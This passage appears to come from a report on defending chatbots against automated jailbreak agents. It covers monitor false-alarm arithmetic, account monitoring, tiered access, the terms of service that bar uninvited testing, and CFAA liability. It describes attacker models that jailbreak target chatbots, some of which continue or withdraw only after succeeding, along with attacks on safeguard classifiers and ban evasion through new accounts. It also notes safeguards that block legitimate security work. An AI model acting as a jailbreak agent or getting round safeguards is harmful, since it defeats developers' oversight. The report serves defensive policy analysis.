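where p is the share of conversations that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. In this example, p is 0.00001 and the answer is 0.9%. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.0009%. Detecting every attack instead of 90% would barely help, since it would add only ten real flags.

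Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations and estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. In 10 million turns, a monitor with the error rates above would flag about 770 of these replies and 10,000 harmless ones, so around 7% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI's estimate counts unsafe replies whatever their cause, so it doesn't measure how common automated attacks are. OpenAI also cautions that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

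A second monitor helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 81 of the 90 attacks and only about ten of the 10,000 innocent conversations, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining flags would be real attacks. In practice, two monitors often make the same mistakes, which makes the gain smaller. Combining a probe with a different kind of classifier is meant to reduce this overlap.

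The number of false alarms also limits how a developer can reasonably respond to a flag. Refusing one answer does little harm, because the user can rephrase the question. But in the first example, closing an account after a single flag would punish an innocent person more than 99 times out of 100.

### One account

Evidence from several conversations is much stronger than evidence from one. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from a million accounts with ten conversations each, and ten of those accounts made all 100 attacks. The developer reviews an account only if the monitor has flagged a set number of its conversations. The third column of this table assumes that false alarms occur at random. The fourth assumes that a fifth of them come from 1,000 chemists, security researchers and other people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, and that the monitor flags about two in ten of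 their conversations.

| Flagged conversations needed | Attackers' accounts found | Innocent accounts, random false alarms | Innocent accounts, concentrated false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | about 9,960 | about 8,860 |
| 2 | 10 | about 45 | about 650 |
| 3 | 10 | fewer than 1 | about 320 |

If false alarms are random, requiring three flags removes almost all of them and still finds every attacker. If they are concentrated in the same accounts, about 320 innocent accounts remain, or 32 for every attacker, because pooling evidence does not correct a monitor that keeps misjudging the same people. Practically all of these accounts belong to the specialists.

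OpenAI's automated systems look for unsafe patterns across an account's conversations that would not be visible at any single moment. For Astra, a safeguard called "safety context" combines signals from different conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is usually not clear from any single message, and Astra improved on its predecessors. This is only indirect evidence about automated attacks, because people in distress are very different from jailbreak agents. There is much less public evidence on account monitoring than on classifiers.

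When an account looks risky, the developer can restrict or monitor it instead of banning it. OpenAI gives such accounts a version of Astra that refuses more requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it trained the model so that the boundary between what it answers and what it refuses could be moved. The company also gives its monitoring systems more context on high-risk users, so that they can detect abuse spread over a longer period. When GPT-5.6's safeguards block a prompt, ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) let the user easily retry on a less capable model. This is a sensible response to a doubtful flag, because an innocent user still gets some help.

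There may be many such users. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as earlier ones. That phrase covers ordinary security work as well as attacks, so the increase reflects greater caution at least as much as greater success at stopping attacks.

*Rate limits* cap the number of messages an account can send in a given period. They slow down an agent that is still searching for a jailbreak but hardly affect someone who already has one that works. If the limit were 2,000 messages a day, one account would need 330 days to send the 660,000 queries in UK AISI's attack on an Anthropic classifier. A limit that low would also hinder a business that uses the model to answer its customers, so developers can't set one strict limit for everybody.

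A ban ends the account's access. It suits cases with strong evidence from many conversations, ideally after a person has reviewed them. Like the stricter model, it affects everything the account holder does, including harmless uses.

### Identity checks and tiered access

A developer can ask users to prove they are legitimate instead of guessing from their messages. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts some blocks for vetted people who do penetration testing, vulnerability research or bug-bounty work. OpenAI offers defenders access through its Daybreak programme. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), Astra's most advanced cyber features would at first go only to a small group of testers. Google also has separate access tiers for its most cyber-capable configurations, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

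Developers can also match safeguards to a model's capabilities. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, the company's most powerful model at the time. This spares users of weaker models some of the false alarms that a more dangerous model might justify.

Tiered access is the best answer to the problem of the 1,000 specialists because it uses information that isn't in the conversation. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off its biological filters so that SecureBio could examine the model's capabilities. This let SecureBio do work that would probably have looked like serious misuse from an ordinary account.

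An exemption helps only people who apply in advance and are accepted. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and thezvi understands from the reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to respond using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. He blames the company for not having applied for an exemption. That criticism is fair for a large technology company, but a small firm may not discover that it needs an exemption until an attacker is already inside its systems.

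Honest jailbreak testers are in an even worse position. They repeatedly send harmful requests, get many refusals and change their wording, so any working account monitoring should find them quickly. A hobbyist with no employer or past publications may have trouble proving good intentions. Developers who ban these testers as soon as their accounts gather enough flags will lose some of the outsiders who would have told them about a jailbreak. Temporarily restricting the accounts and letting testers explain and appeal would do the developer little harm by comparison.

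### The privacy objection

In the example, the developer has to keep records on a million people to find ten attackers. Many conversations with chatbots concern health, money or relationships, and a record that someone triggered a self-harm classifier is sensitive even without the conversation's text. A false alarm can also lead an employee to read a conversation that the user thought was private.

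Developers can make account monitoring less intrusive by storing scores instead of full conversations, deleting the scores after a fixed time, and letting staff read the text only after several flags. Each measure has a drawback. Short retention, for instance, makes it harder to recognise an attack spread over months.

Letting users opt out is a good rule for research, but it would make an attack monitor useless, because attackers would opt out. OpenAI followed this rule in its GPT-5.6 simulation, which analysed only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. The case for compulsory monitoring is strong for help with biological weapons, where one missed attack could be catastrophic. It is much weaker for insults or forbidden fiction, where a developer could rely on checks within the session and accept that some attacks will succeed.

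### Many accounts

The widest monitoring covers attackers who use several accounts and groups that share a jailbreak. A developer can look for accounts that share payment details or send nearly identical messages, then consider their flags together. Li and colleagues argue that a monitor can recognise some attacks only by linking separate sessions, because no single session contains enough evidence. They base this on an analysis of how the attacks work and didn't test such a monitor.

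Identity checks make rate limits harder to evade. Someone who reaches the limit on one account can try to open another, but the checks make this take more effort and leave more evidence connecting the accounts.

When developers link accounts, they may also mistake students on one university network, or customers of one company that resells access to a model, for a coordinated group. If the developer bans the whole group, one attacker can get many unrelated users banned. A link between accounts therefore justifies closer review but is a poor basis for a ban on its own.

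No developer can use this method across the industry, since each sees only the part of an agent's run that takes place on its own service. Developers could pool data about their users, but that would make the privacy problem much worse. Sharing the jailbreaks they find is less intrusive, since a developer can test its own models against a reported jailbreak without learning who used it.

### When the attacker model refuses

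The company that hosts the attacker model may have the clearest evidence of an attack because, unlike the target's provider, it receives the operator's instructions. In the experiments by Hagendorff and colleagues, the attacker's system prompt contained both the harmful goal and the order to jailbreak the target. Refusing that prompt would stop the attack before the target received anything.

The models they tested seldom provided that protection. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that a jailbreak had worked and withdrew, citing ethical or safety concerns, but only after the target had given the harmful answer. It obtained top-scoring answers to 90% of the requests across all nine targets, compared with 87% for Grok 3 Mini and 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3 235B did much worse, apparently because of confusion rather than refusal. The researchers chose DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker in a control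 experiment partly because its weak safety training made it unlikely to refuse.

Hagendorff and colleagues want developers to train models not to act as jailbreak agents, as well as to resist being jailbroken. This would help with hosted models, but less with open-weight ones, which an operator can run privately and retrain. It could also hinder legitimate testing. OpenAI can train its own attacker, GPT-Red, but a small security firm may depend on a commercial model that would now refuse the work. Developers could make exceptions for verified testers here too, but people who can't get verified would face the same difficulties.

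### Patches and bounties

Developers also look for jailbreaks themselves and try to fix them before many people use them. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A single A100 would have needed about 80 years. The company said it would continue the search after release. Its staff reproduce each reported jailbreak, fix it and test again. For Astra, OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to investigate new findings.

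Fixing a jailbreak protects the model against everyone who has it, whichever account they use, so developers avoid much of the difficulty of linking accounts. But the fix may stop only that jailbreak and close variants, so passing a retest doesn't show that the model has improved more generally. A hurried fix can also block harmless requests, so developers have reason to test those at the same time.

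Bug bounties pay outsiders to find such problems and, within their rules, give them permission to look. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI launched one for biological risks on the day it published the GPT-5.5 system card. Anthropic had its newer classifiers tested through a similar programme, with support from the bounty company HackerOne. People who find a working jailbreak have little reason to report it if they could gain more by using it another way, or if they expect a ban instead of a payment.

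## What the terms of service forbid

A university team wants to find out which of two commercial chatbots resists jailbreaks better. It rents an attacker model from provider A and runs it for 50,000 turns against the chatbots of providers B and C. None of the three companies has agreed to the test. The team plans to publish its success rates and report any jailbreak to the company concerned.

Three contracts bind the team, one with each provider. The contract with A is easy to overlook because the team isn't attacking A's model, but that model writes all 50,000 hostile messages, while B and C may receive only 25,000 each.

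A cloud platform adds a fourth contract. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI must also follow the platform's policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still applies to them, because it covers everyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's services, including cloud customers. If C's model runs on such a platform, the team needs permission from C and perhaps from the platform.

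It may also be unclear who the customer is. OpenAI and Anthropic both require anyone who accepts their business terms for an organisation to have authority to bind it. If a doctoral student clicks "I agree" without that authority, the university may deny that it ever agreed, which could leave the student answerable for the account. According to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the company may also move a personal account with a university email address into the university's business account, where an administrator can read its content and restrict access.

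### Consumer and business contracts

If B is OpenAI and C is Anthropic, the team's obligations depend partly on how it connects. Each company has one contract for consumers, who use an app or website, and another for businesses and developers, who usually connect their own software through an *API* (application programming interface). Its usage policy applies to both groups.

The table compares OpenAI's consumer terms with Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), and OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. To *indemnify* a company is to cover its losses from certain claims, usually brought by others.

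| | OpenAI, consumer | OpenAI, business | Anthropic, consumer | Anthropic, business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated messages | No automated extraction of outputs | Allowed through the API, within usage limits | Banned without an API key or explicit permission | Allowed through the API |
| Training models on outputs | Banned for rival models | Banned for rival models, with limited exceptions | Banned without authorisation | Banned without authorisation |
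| Cap on what the customer may owe | None | Twelve months' fees, with exceptions | None | Twelve months' fees, except for indemnity |
| Customer must indemnify the company | Organisations only | Yes | Yes, individuals too | Yes |

The OpenAI business column is based on the May 2025 edition of the terms. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a newer edition in force since 1 January 2026, so the wording may now differ. It lists Anthropic's commercial terms as dated 17 June 2025.

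Usage policies change more often. The current OpenAI policy took effect on 20 November 2026, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates Anthropic's to 12 November 2026. A test that ran from October to December would have spanned both changes, so the team should keep a copy of each policy version with the test logs.

### Jailbreaking without permission

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". The ban on testing matters most when an attack fails. If the chatbot refused all 25,000 times, the team could argue that it hadn't circumvented any safeguards, but it would still have run a safety test OpenAI hadn't asked for.

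Anthropic bans users from intentionally bypassing or interfering with its guardrails without prior authorisation, and names jailbreaking as an example. A failed jailbreak could still be a breach, because Anthropic's description of the banned conduct includes instructing the model to produce harmful outputs. The ban's wording leaves the team slightly more room to argue that a failed attempt is not a breach, since a refused request bypasses nothing, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument.

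OpenAI's policy doesn't define "unsolicited", and it allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" subject to its other rules. A researcher who sends each harmful request once, in plain words, to count refusals could cite that permission, though OpenAI could respond by citing its ban on unsolicited testing. An adaptive agent is a much clearer case of banned testing because its purpose is to get past refusals.

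OpenAI's *Education terms* contain the same ban on bypassing protective measures, so being an academic doesn't exempt a researcher. ConductAtlas quotes an identical ban from the company's consumer terms for the EU.

OpenAI may grant a partner an exception to certain restrictions, but the exception applies only to that partner and the approved use, subject to any conditions attached. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the approved form of outside testing, in which OpenAI selects the testers and decides what access they get. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify what form authorisation must take, so the safest is a written statement naming the accounts, models, dates and types of attack.

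Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences lift some blocks for accepted users. They don't by themselves authorise anyone to attack the safeguards that remain, so they are no substitute for such a statement.

### The contract for the attacker model

Suppose instead that A is Anthropic and the team uses Claude to write the attacks on B and C. Anthropic bans using its services to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms", so the team would breach its contract with Anthropic by jailbreaking another company's chatbot.

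If A is OpenAI, the result is less certain. OpenAI's ban on circumvention applies to "our" safeguards, meaning its own. Its ban on unsolicited safety testing is not limited to OpenAI's systems, and an uninvited test of C's chatbot fits that wording.

Permission from the target's owner may solve only part of this problem. A test the owner has invited is hard to call unsolicited, so a team using an OpenAI attacker model is in a fairly good position. A team using Claude would no longer be breaking the target company's terms, but it would still be bypassing that company's guardrails, which Anthropic's wording also covers. Anthropic lists this rule among fraudulent, abusive and predatory practices, so it probably wasn't aimed at invited testers. The team could reasonably argue this in a dispute, but emailing Anthropic before the test would be easier.

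### Harmful requests, automation and accounts

A test set of harmful requests covers many of the uses that the companies forbid. OpenAI, for example, bans using its services for weapons development and fraud, among other uses. A team that asks for bomb instructions to see whether the chatbot refuses isn't developing a weapon, so it can fairly argue that it broke only the rules on safeguards and testing.

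That argument fails where a company forbids the request itself. Anthropic, for example, bans requests for sexually explicit material. It also bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". A long hostile conversation might resemble such behavior, although a researcher could reply that the test was not needless. Sexual material involving children should stay out of any test set. Neither company mentions a research exception for it, and both say they report it to outside authorities.

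Sending 50,000 automated messages through an API isn't a breach in itself, since businesses use APIs for that purpose. Running the same agent through a consumer account would breach Anthropic's ban on bots and probably OpenAI's ban on automatically extracting outputs. This limits research because most people use the consumer app, and its safeguards may differ from the API's. Without special permission, the team can automate tests only on the API and has to test the app by hand.

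Spreading the run over several accounts is riskier than running it slowly through one. OpenAI bans business customers from circumventing rate limits and usage limits, sharing logins, and transferring API keys to or from third parties. Anthropic bans creating multiple accounts to avoid detection or get around guardrails. A laboratory may therefore keep separate Anthropic accounts for separate projects, but may not use them to hide a single attack.

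### What the team may do with the transcripts

An attacker model that only reads earlier replies isn't being trained on them in the contractual sense, because its parameters don't change. But if the team uses the replies to retrain the attacker or build a safeguard classifier, the team is training a model on the outputs. Anthropic requires authorisation for that, whatever the model is for.

OpenAI's rule covers models meant as alternatives to or substitutes for its own. The November 2026 edition extends it to scores, labels and rewards, and to evaluation outputs that someone later supplies to train such models. The rule applies even to people who don't train the final model themselves, so a team that gives its transcripts to a company building a rival chatbot could be in breach. Publishing a few excerpts in a paper is different.

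It is harder to say whether the terms forbid classifiers built from outputs. An older edition of OpenAI's *Business Terms* expressly allowed customers to build them if they did not distribute them to others. A small filter that recognises jailbreaks is hardly a substitute for ChatGPT. But OpenAI gives developers moderation tools, so someone who sells a competing filter has a weaker case than a university that keeps one for research.

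A breach could also make it unclear who owns the transcripts. Anthropic transfers whatever rights it has in Claude's outputs to business customers "subject to" their compliance with the terms, while OpenAI's transfer has no such condition.

The team's attacks may not stay confidential. Anthropic may keep and review inputs and outputs from models it designates as "Covered Models", even if it had promised a customer not to retain them. It also tells consumers that it may train models on their flagged conversations even after they have opted out of training. An unpublished jailbreak sent through such an account may reach the developer before the team has written its report.

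### Suspension and lost data

A provider can suspend an account without going to court. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can respond with measures such as a warning or a lower message limit. Under its consumer terms, it can also suspend access at any time without notice. OpenAI can suspend consumers if it decides they broke its terms or could cause harm, but they can appeal.

On a university account, one team's breach can affect people who had nothing to do with it. If an individual user breaks the rules, OpenAI may ask the university to suspend that user. OpenAI may also suspend the whole service if the university itself has broken the agreement, and the university is responsible for everything its users do. A medical researcher on the same account could lose access in the middle of an unrelated study.

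Losing A would be worse for the experiment than losing B. The team could continue testing C without B, but losing A would leave it with no attacker model. It would have to use a different one for the remaining turns, which would make the results hard to combine.

The team can also lose its data. OpenAI's business agreement says the company will delete customer content within thirty days of termination, but it may keep abusive content. It may also share information about that content where reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people, which might allow it to warn C about the team. Anthropic accepts no liability for data lost through a suspension. The team should save its own copy of every message during the test, since the provider could otherwise end up with a better record than the team.

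### Damages

To win damages, a provider normally has to prove that the breach caused it a loss and how large the loss was. That would be difficult here. At a hypothetical price of five cents a turn, the team would have paid OpenAI $1,250 for its 25,000 replies. OpenAI might claim the cost of investigating the account and fixing the jailbreak. The team could answer that the weakness already existed and that OpenAI is better off knowing about it.

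The contract's liability cap gives the team limited protection. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement normally limits a business customer's liability to the fees it paid over the previous twelve months. If the university spends $200,000 a year on OpenAI's services, its cap is $200,000, even if the test cost only $1,250. The cap also doesn't apply to "wilful misconduct", and jailbreaks are always deliberate. A good-faith test may not count as misconduct, but a university lawyer would be right to worry that it could.

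The agreement also normally protects each side from claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but a customer who bypasses safety measures loses that protection. OpenAI could therefore try to claim the profits it lost from customers who left after reading about the jailbreak, although it would have to prove that they left for that reason.

Anthropic's commercial terms are milder on this point. They exclude indirect losses and cap each side's liability at twelve months' fees. There is an exception for indemnity, but none for bypassing safeguards. Both limits apply only as far as the law permits, and a court or arbitrator might not let them protect someone who deliberately caused harm.

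The liability caps in both companies' consumer terms limit only what the company may owe. The terms set no limit on what a hobbyist with a $20 subscription may owe, though in his case too a loss would be hard to prove.

### Indemnity, injunctions and arbitration

Indemnity clauses matter most if the test harms someone outside the contract. For example, if a chatbot produces a false accusation against a real person and the team publishes it, that person might sue the chatbot's developer. Under both business contracts, the university could have to pay the developer's costs, with no cap. Anthropic also requires this of individual consumers, but OpenAI doesn't. Anthropic's consumer clause covers even an alleged breach and isn't limited to claims by third parties.

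A provider that can't prove a financial loss may still ask a court for an *injunction*, an order to stop. OpenAI exempts such requests from mandatory arbitration when they concern abuse of its services, and Anthropic also leaves both sides free to seek them. An injunction would add little against someone whose only account the company can close, but it would be more useful against a person who keeps returning after being banned.

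Most other disputes go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. Consumers can opt out of arbitration with OpenAI within thirty days of creating an account. Anthropic's business customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK arbitrate in Dublin under Irish law, while those elsewhere arbitrate in San Francisco under California law. A team at a French university in a dispute with all its providers could face separate proceedings in different places over the same 50,000 turns.

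### What companies have done to researchers

A company's contract may allow it to close accounts even if it has never closed a researcher's. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes actual enforcement, including revoked access, against people who may be planning violence, but that is poor evidence of how the company treats a university team.

The closest evidence is UK AISI's view that the companies would probably have banned an ordinary account for attacking their classifiers as AISI did. AISI's researchers know these safeguards well, so their view deserves some weight, but it isn't a record of a suspension.

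Published studies don't show how much testing the companies tolerate either. Hagendorff and colleagues published a test about half the size of the university team's, but publication is weak evidence that the companies consented. A team could publish much the same paper whether it had permission or nobody noticed it, and a team that lost its accounts in the first week might publish nothing. Arbitration is also usually private, so a lack of reported disputes would not prove that there had been none.

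The most plausible penalty for a first uninvited test is a closed account. Closing an account takes the provider almost no effort, whereas a claim for damages would take months, recover little and probably attract criticism from other researchers. The chance of a large claim is hard to estimate but looks low, at least if nobody outside the test suffers harm.

### A company that tests its own product

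The bookshop from earlier has a better case than the university, because the chatbot on its website is its own product. It also has a good reason to test the chatbot, since both OpenAI and Anthropic make business customers responsible for checking whether outputs suit their purpose.

But the bookshop set only some of the rules the model follows. Its system prompt tells the model to keep the endings of novels secret, and the bookshop can surely hire a firm to try to extract them. The provider, however, set the rule against explaining how to make explosives. Anthropic permits security research on systems that customers own or operate, but that permission is part of its rules on breaking into computer systems. The ban on jailbreaking is in another part of the policy and has its own authorisation requirement.

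The bookshop can stay within the terms by limiting the agent to goals that test the shop's own rules, such as whether the chatbot reveals the murderer in a novel, promises refunds the shop doesn't offer, or insults customers. An agent allowed to attempt anything would soon try to bypass the provider's safeguards. Because OpenAI bans customers from permitting their users to do this, the bookshop would be responsible for the testing firm's attacks as well as its own.

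OpenAI promises to indemnify API customers if an output infringes someone's copyright, but according to its *Service terms* (2026), that promise doesn't apply if the customer or its users disabled or ignored relevant safety features. If the firm jailbreaks the bookshop's chatbot into reproducing three chapters of a new thriller and the bookshop then puts them in a public report, the bookshop would probably have to deal with any copyright claim from the publisher without OpenAI's indemnity.

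### A tester who opens a new account after a ban

Suppose B bans the university team halfway through, and a team member registers again with a personal email address. If B is Anthropic, this clearly breaches its policy, which prohibits users from evading a ban through a new or existing account and from giving access to someone it has banned. A colleague who lends the team a login also breaches the policy, even if he never sends a message himself. The same policy applies to access through Amazon Bedrock.

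OpenAI's usage policy has no separate rule on opening new accounts after a ban. The team member would still have to give accurate registration details and avoid circumventing restrictions on the service, so using a false name would itself be a breach. Even under a real name, they would be using the new account to continue the testing that led OpenAI to close the old one.

Opening a second account after the ban also weakens the team's position in any later dispute. Before the ban, the team could say it had misunderstood a vague phrase such as "unsolicited safety testing", but now it knows that the company objects. That knowledge makes "wilful misconduct" easier to argue and an injunction easier to justify. It may also affect whether the access was a crime, which is a separate question under computer-misuse law.

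Other people at the university may normally continue their own unrelated work, because they aren't helping anyone evade the ban. The team can still appeal, ask for written permission, or finish the study with C and report B's results only up to the date of the ban.

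## Whether a jailbreak is unauthorised access or circumvention

A provider can close an account or sue when a user breaks its terms. A US prosecutor who wanted to treat a jailbreak as a crime would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The Act makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed authorised access, and thereby obtain information. It covers practically any computer connected to the internet, and penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison. A company that suffers damage or loss can also bring a civil claim under the Act.

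No US court appears to have decided whether jailbreaking a chatbot through one's own account violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and legal writers differ. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues warned in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) that testing the security of any operational system could violate the Act. An essay in Lawfare argues that using a prompt to get past a code-based restriction is unauthorised access. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), think there is a reasonable case for liability but also room for narrower readings. They call the attack "prompt injection", though their main example, a user who gets a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb, is a jailbreak.

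The argument for liability is that a safeguard is a gate, that a jailbreak takes the user through a gate that is closed to them, and that the user thereby obtains information they have no right to. All three premises depend on what the Supreme Court meant by a "gate".

### The gate in Van Buren

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database for around $5,000. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The request was part of an FBI sting. A court convicted him and sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

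The case depended on the meaning of "so". A person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government took this to mean information the person could not properly obtain in the circumstances, including for that purpose, while the Court took it to mean information they could not properly obtain by using that computer. In the Court's example, someone who has access to Folder Y but not Folder X commits this offence by taking a file from Folder X, but not by taking one from Folder Y for a forbidden purpose. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". Van Buren had access to the information he obtained, so his motive didn't matter.

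The Court also worried that the government's reading would make criminals of ordinary people. An employee who read the news on a work computer would be a criminal, and so might anyone who used a pseudonym on Facebook. Liability would depend on how private companies worded their rules. That objection applies well to chatbots, because providers revise their usage policies from time to time. If those policies determined whether access was authorised, a revision could make a previously lawful message criminal.

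But the Court left open whether a gate must be technological or can also come from a contract or policy, in a footnote that Kerr (2021) quotes in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*. Kerr found this puzzling, since the Court had just refused to let a workplace policy decide the case. Another footnote suggests that the test may be authentication, meaning whether a user's credentials let them past the gate. Kerr prefers that test, but he is not a neutral observer, because he argued for a narrow reading of the CFAA in a brief to the Court.

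An earlier case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Sandvig v. Sessions* (later renamed *Sandvig v. Barr*), involved academics who planned to give employment websites false information to test for race and sex discrimination. This would have broken the sites' terms, so they challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) before starting. In March 2020 the court concluded that merely breaking a consumer website's terms was not a crime under the CFAA, and dismissed the case as moot. The decision helps a team accused only of "unsolicited safety testing". It helps less with a jailbreak, because the academics didn't plan to defeat a filter. Other courts also don't have to follow it.

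### Whether a safeguard is a gate

The best argument for treating a safeguard classifier as a gate is that it is software, so a prosecutor could point to the block itself without relying on the terms of service. It wouldn't matter much that the filter had failed, since otherwise every successful hacker would have a defence. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, dated 19 May 2022, a technological barrier need not be impenetrable or succeed in keeping the defendant out.

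Unlike a password gate, a classifier screens messages rather than people, so it is hard to say whether the gate is up or down for a particular user. A chemistry student may get an answer, a refusal and another answer within ten minutes, and FAR.AI's tests showed that this can happen even with identical requests. Kerr distinguishes real barriers from "speed bumps", restrictions that slow a visitor without making entry a trespass, and says the line rests partly on shared social expectations. Most refusals by a public chatbot look more like speed bumps. A refusal that comes from the model's training is an even weaker gate, because no separate program checks the request and the model just produces a different reply.

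Identity checks could change this. OpenAI planned to reserve Astra's most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers, a restriction based on who the user is. An ordinary customer who uses a jailbreak to reach those features has bypassed something much closer to a login than a message filter is. Developers who switch from filtering everyone's messages to verifying particular users may therefore strengthen their legal position as well as their security.

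The Justice Department holds itself to a stricter standard than the Act clearly requires. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as files or user accounts, and the defendant knowingly entered an area that was unconditionally closed to them. If a chatbot will discuss a subject when a request is worded one way but not another, that subject is hard to describe as unconditionally closed.

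### Whether the user goes through it

Albert and colleagues conclude that someone with no right to use a chatbot is clearly liable if they break in and extract information with a prompt. Most jailbreakers, however, have an account and type into the box the provider gave them. For them, the question is whether they have entered another "area" of the system, and nobody knows how a court would divide up a language model. It could treat the input box, the system prompt and the model as three areas or one.

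Albert and colleagues find two tests in *Van Buren*. In some passages, the Court describes exceeding access as entering a part of the computer that is closed to the user. A jailbreaker who only types into the input box hasn't entered a closed part. They compare the jailbreaker to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks someone inside into revealing a secret. Elsewhere, the Court describes the offence as obtaining information located in an off-limits area. On that wording, obtaining the secret might be enough.

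The "entering" test seems the better reading, because the Court said that "access" in computing means entry and used that idea to explain both halves of the offence. The technology also supports this reading. David C observes that a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, so it is difficult to call the system prompt a separate area that a user enters.

Having typed only into the prompt box can't be a complete defence. In an SQL injection attack, a person also uses only the form a website provides, but types database commands into it and gets back records that should have stayed private. According to Albert and colleagues, Kerr regards such attacks as unauthorised and illegal. If he is right, what the system returns must matter as well as where the attacker typed.

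### Whether the user obtains information "in the computer"

The CFAA's definition concerns "information in the computer". Unlike a database record, instructions for making an explosive usually don't exist there as text before the attacker asks for them. The model writes them in response to the request, may get them wrong, and may write something different next time. Comparing the model's parameters to a file in a closed folder would be a big stretch, even if one could say that they already contained the knowledge.

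Other outputs fit the statute better. If the bookshop stores the endings of its novels in a database that only staff accounts can open, a customer who gets the chatbot to fetch one has obtained something from an area closed to customers. Fetching another shopper's address would be an even clearer case. The Justice Department says it may prosecute someone who has permission to use only their own account on a web service and gets into somebody else's. A system prompt is an intermediate case. It is stored text, but Anthropic publishes its own system prompts, so Anthropic could hardly call their contents off limits.

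The availability of the same information elsewhere is no defence. In *Van Buren*, the Court gave the example of an employee who breaks the law by downloading a restricted personnel file, even though he could have asked for a paper copy down the hall. A jailbreaker who extracts a private record therefore cannot defend himself by showing that a library also has it. If the model composed a recipe itself, the better argument is that there was no restricted file to access.

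This is the weakest of the three premises for a typical jailbreak test, but the strongest for a test that targets stored secrets. The legal risk therefore depends partly on which harmful requests the test uses, even with the same agent and account.

### Good faith, and what a company can sue for

The CFAA has no defence for good intentions. Albert and colleagues explain that courts ask whether the person meant to gain the access, not whether they meant harm. Researchers' protection comes from Justice Department policy, which says prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to make that kind of device or service safer.

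A team that reports its jailbreaks has a good case that it meets this description, but one that publishes working attack transcripts would have more trouble with the requirement to avoid harm. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak is a "security flaw", since several companies exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. Defendants cannot enforce the policy, and the department can change it. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* adds that the policy does not affect civil claims, so a provider could sue a researcher whom prosecutors had declined to charge.

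A provider would first have to show enough loss, and Albert and colleagues put the minimum at $5,000. The Act counts the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, but the Court in *Van Buren* said that the definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harm, such as corrupted files. A jailbreak normally corrupts nothing, so the week an engineer spends fixing one may not count as loss.

The Act also makes it an offence to knowingly send code or commands and thereby intentionally damage a computer, which doesn't depend on gates or areas. Albert and colleagues think a prompt may count as a command, but that extracting information isn't damage because the system still works as well as before. Courts have applied the offence to mass emails that overwhelmed a system, so an agent that floods the bookshop's small server until it stops responding could cause its operator a legal problem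 unrelated to jailbreaking.

Companies sometimes describe prompting as hacking. In February 2024 OpenAI told a New York court that the *New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. Albert and colleagues cite this as evidence of the risk to researchers. It is fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss the newspaper's copyright claim, not suing the newspaper under the CFAA.

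### Coming back after a ban

A person's access can become unauthorised once a provider has told them to stay away. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook users had voluntarily given their login details to another company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, still let Facebook revoke the company's access. The court treated the company's continued access after a cease-and-desist letter, a written demand to stop, as unauthorised.

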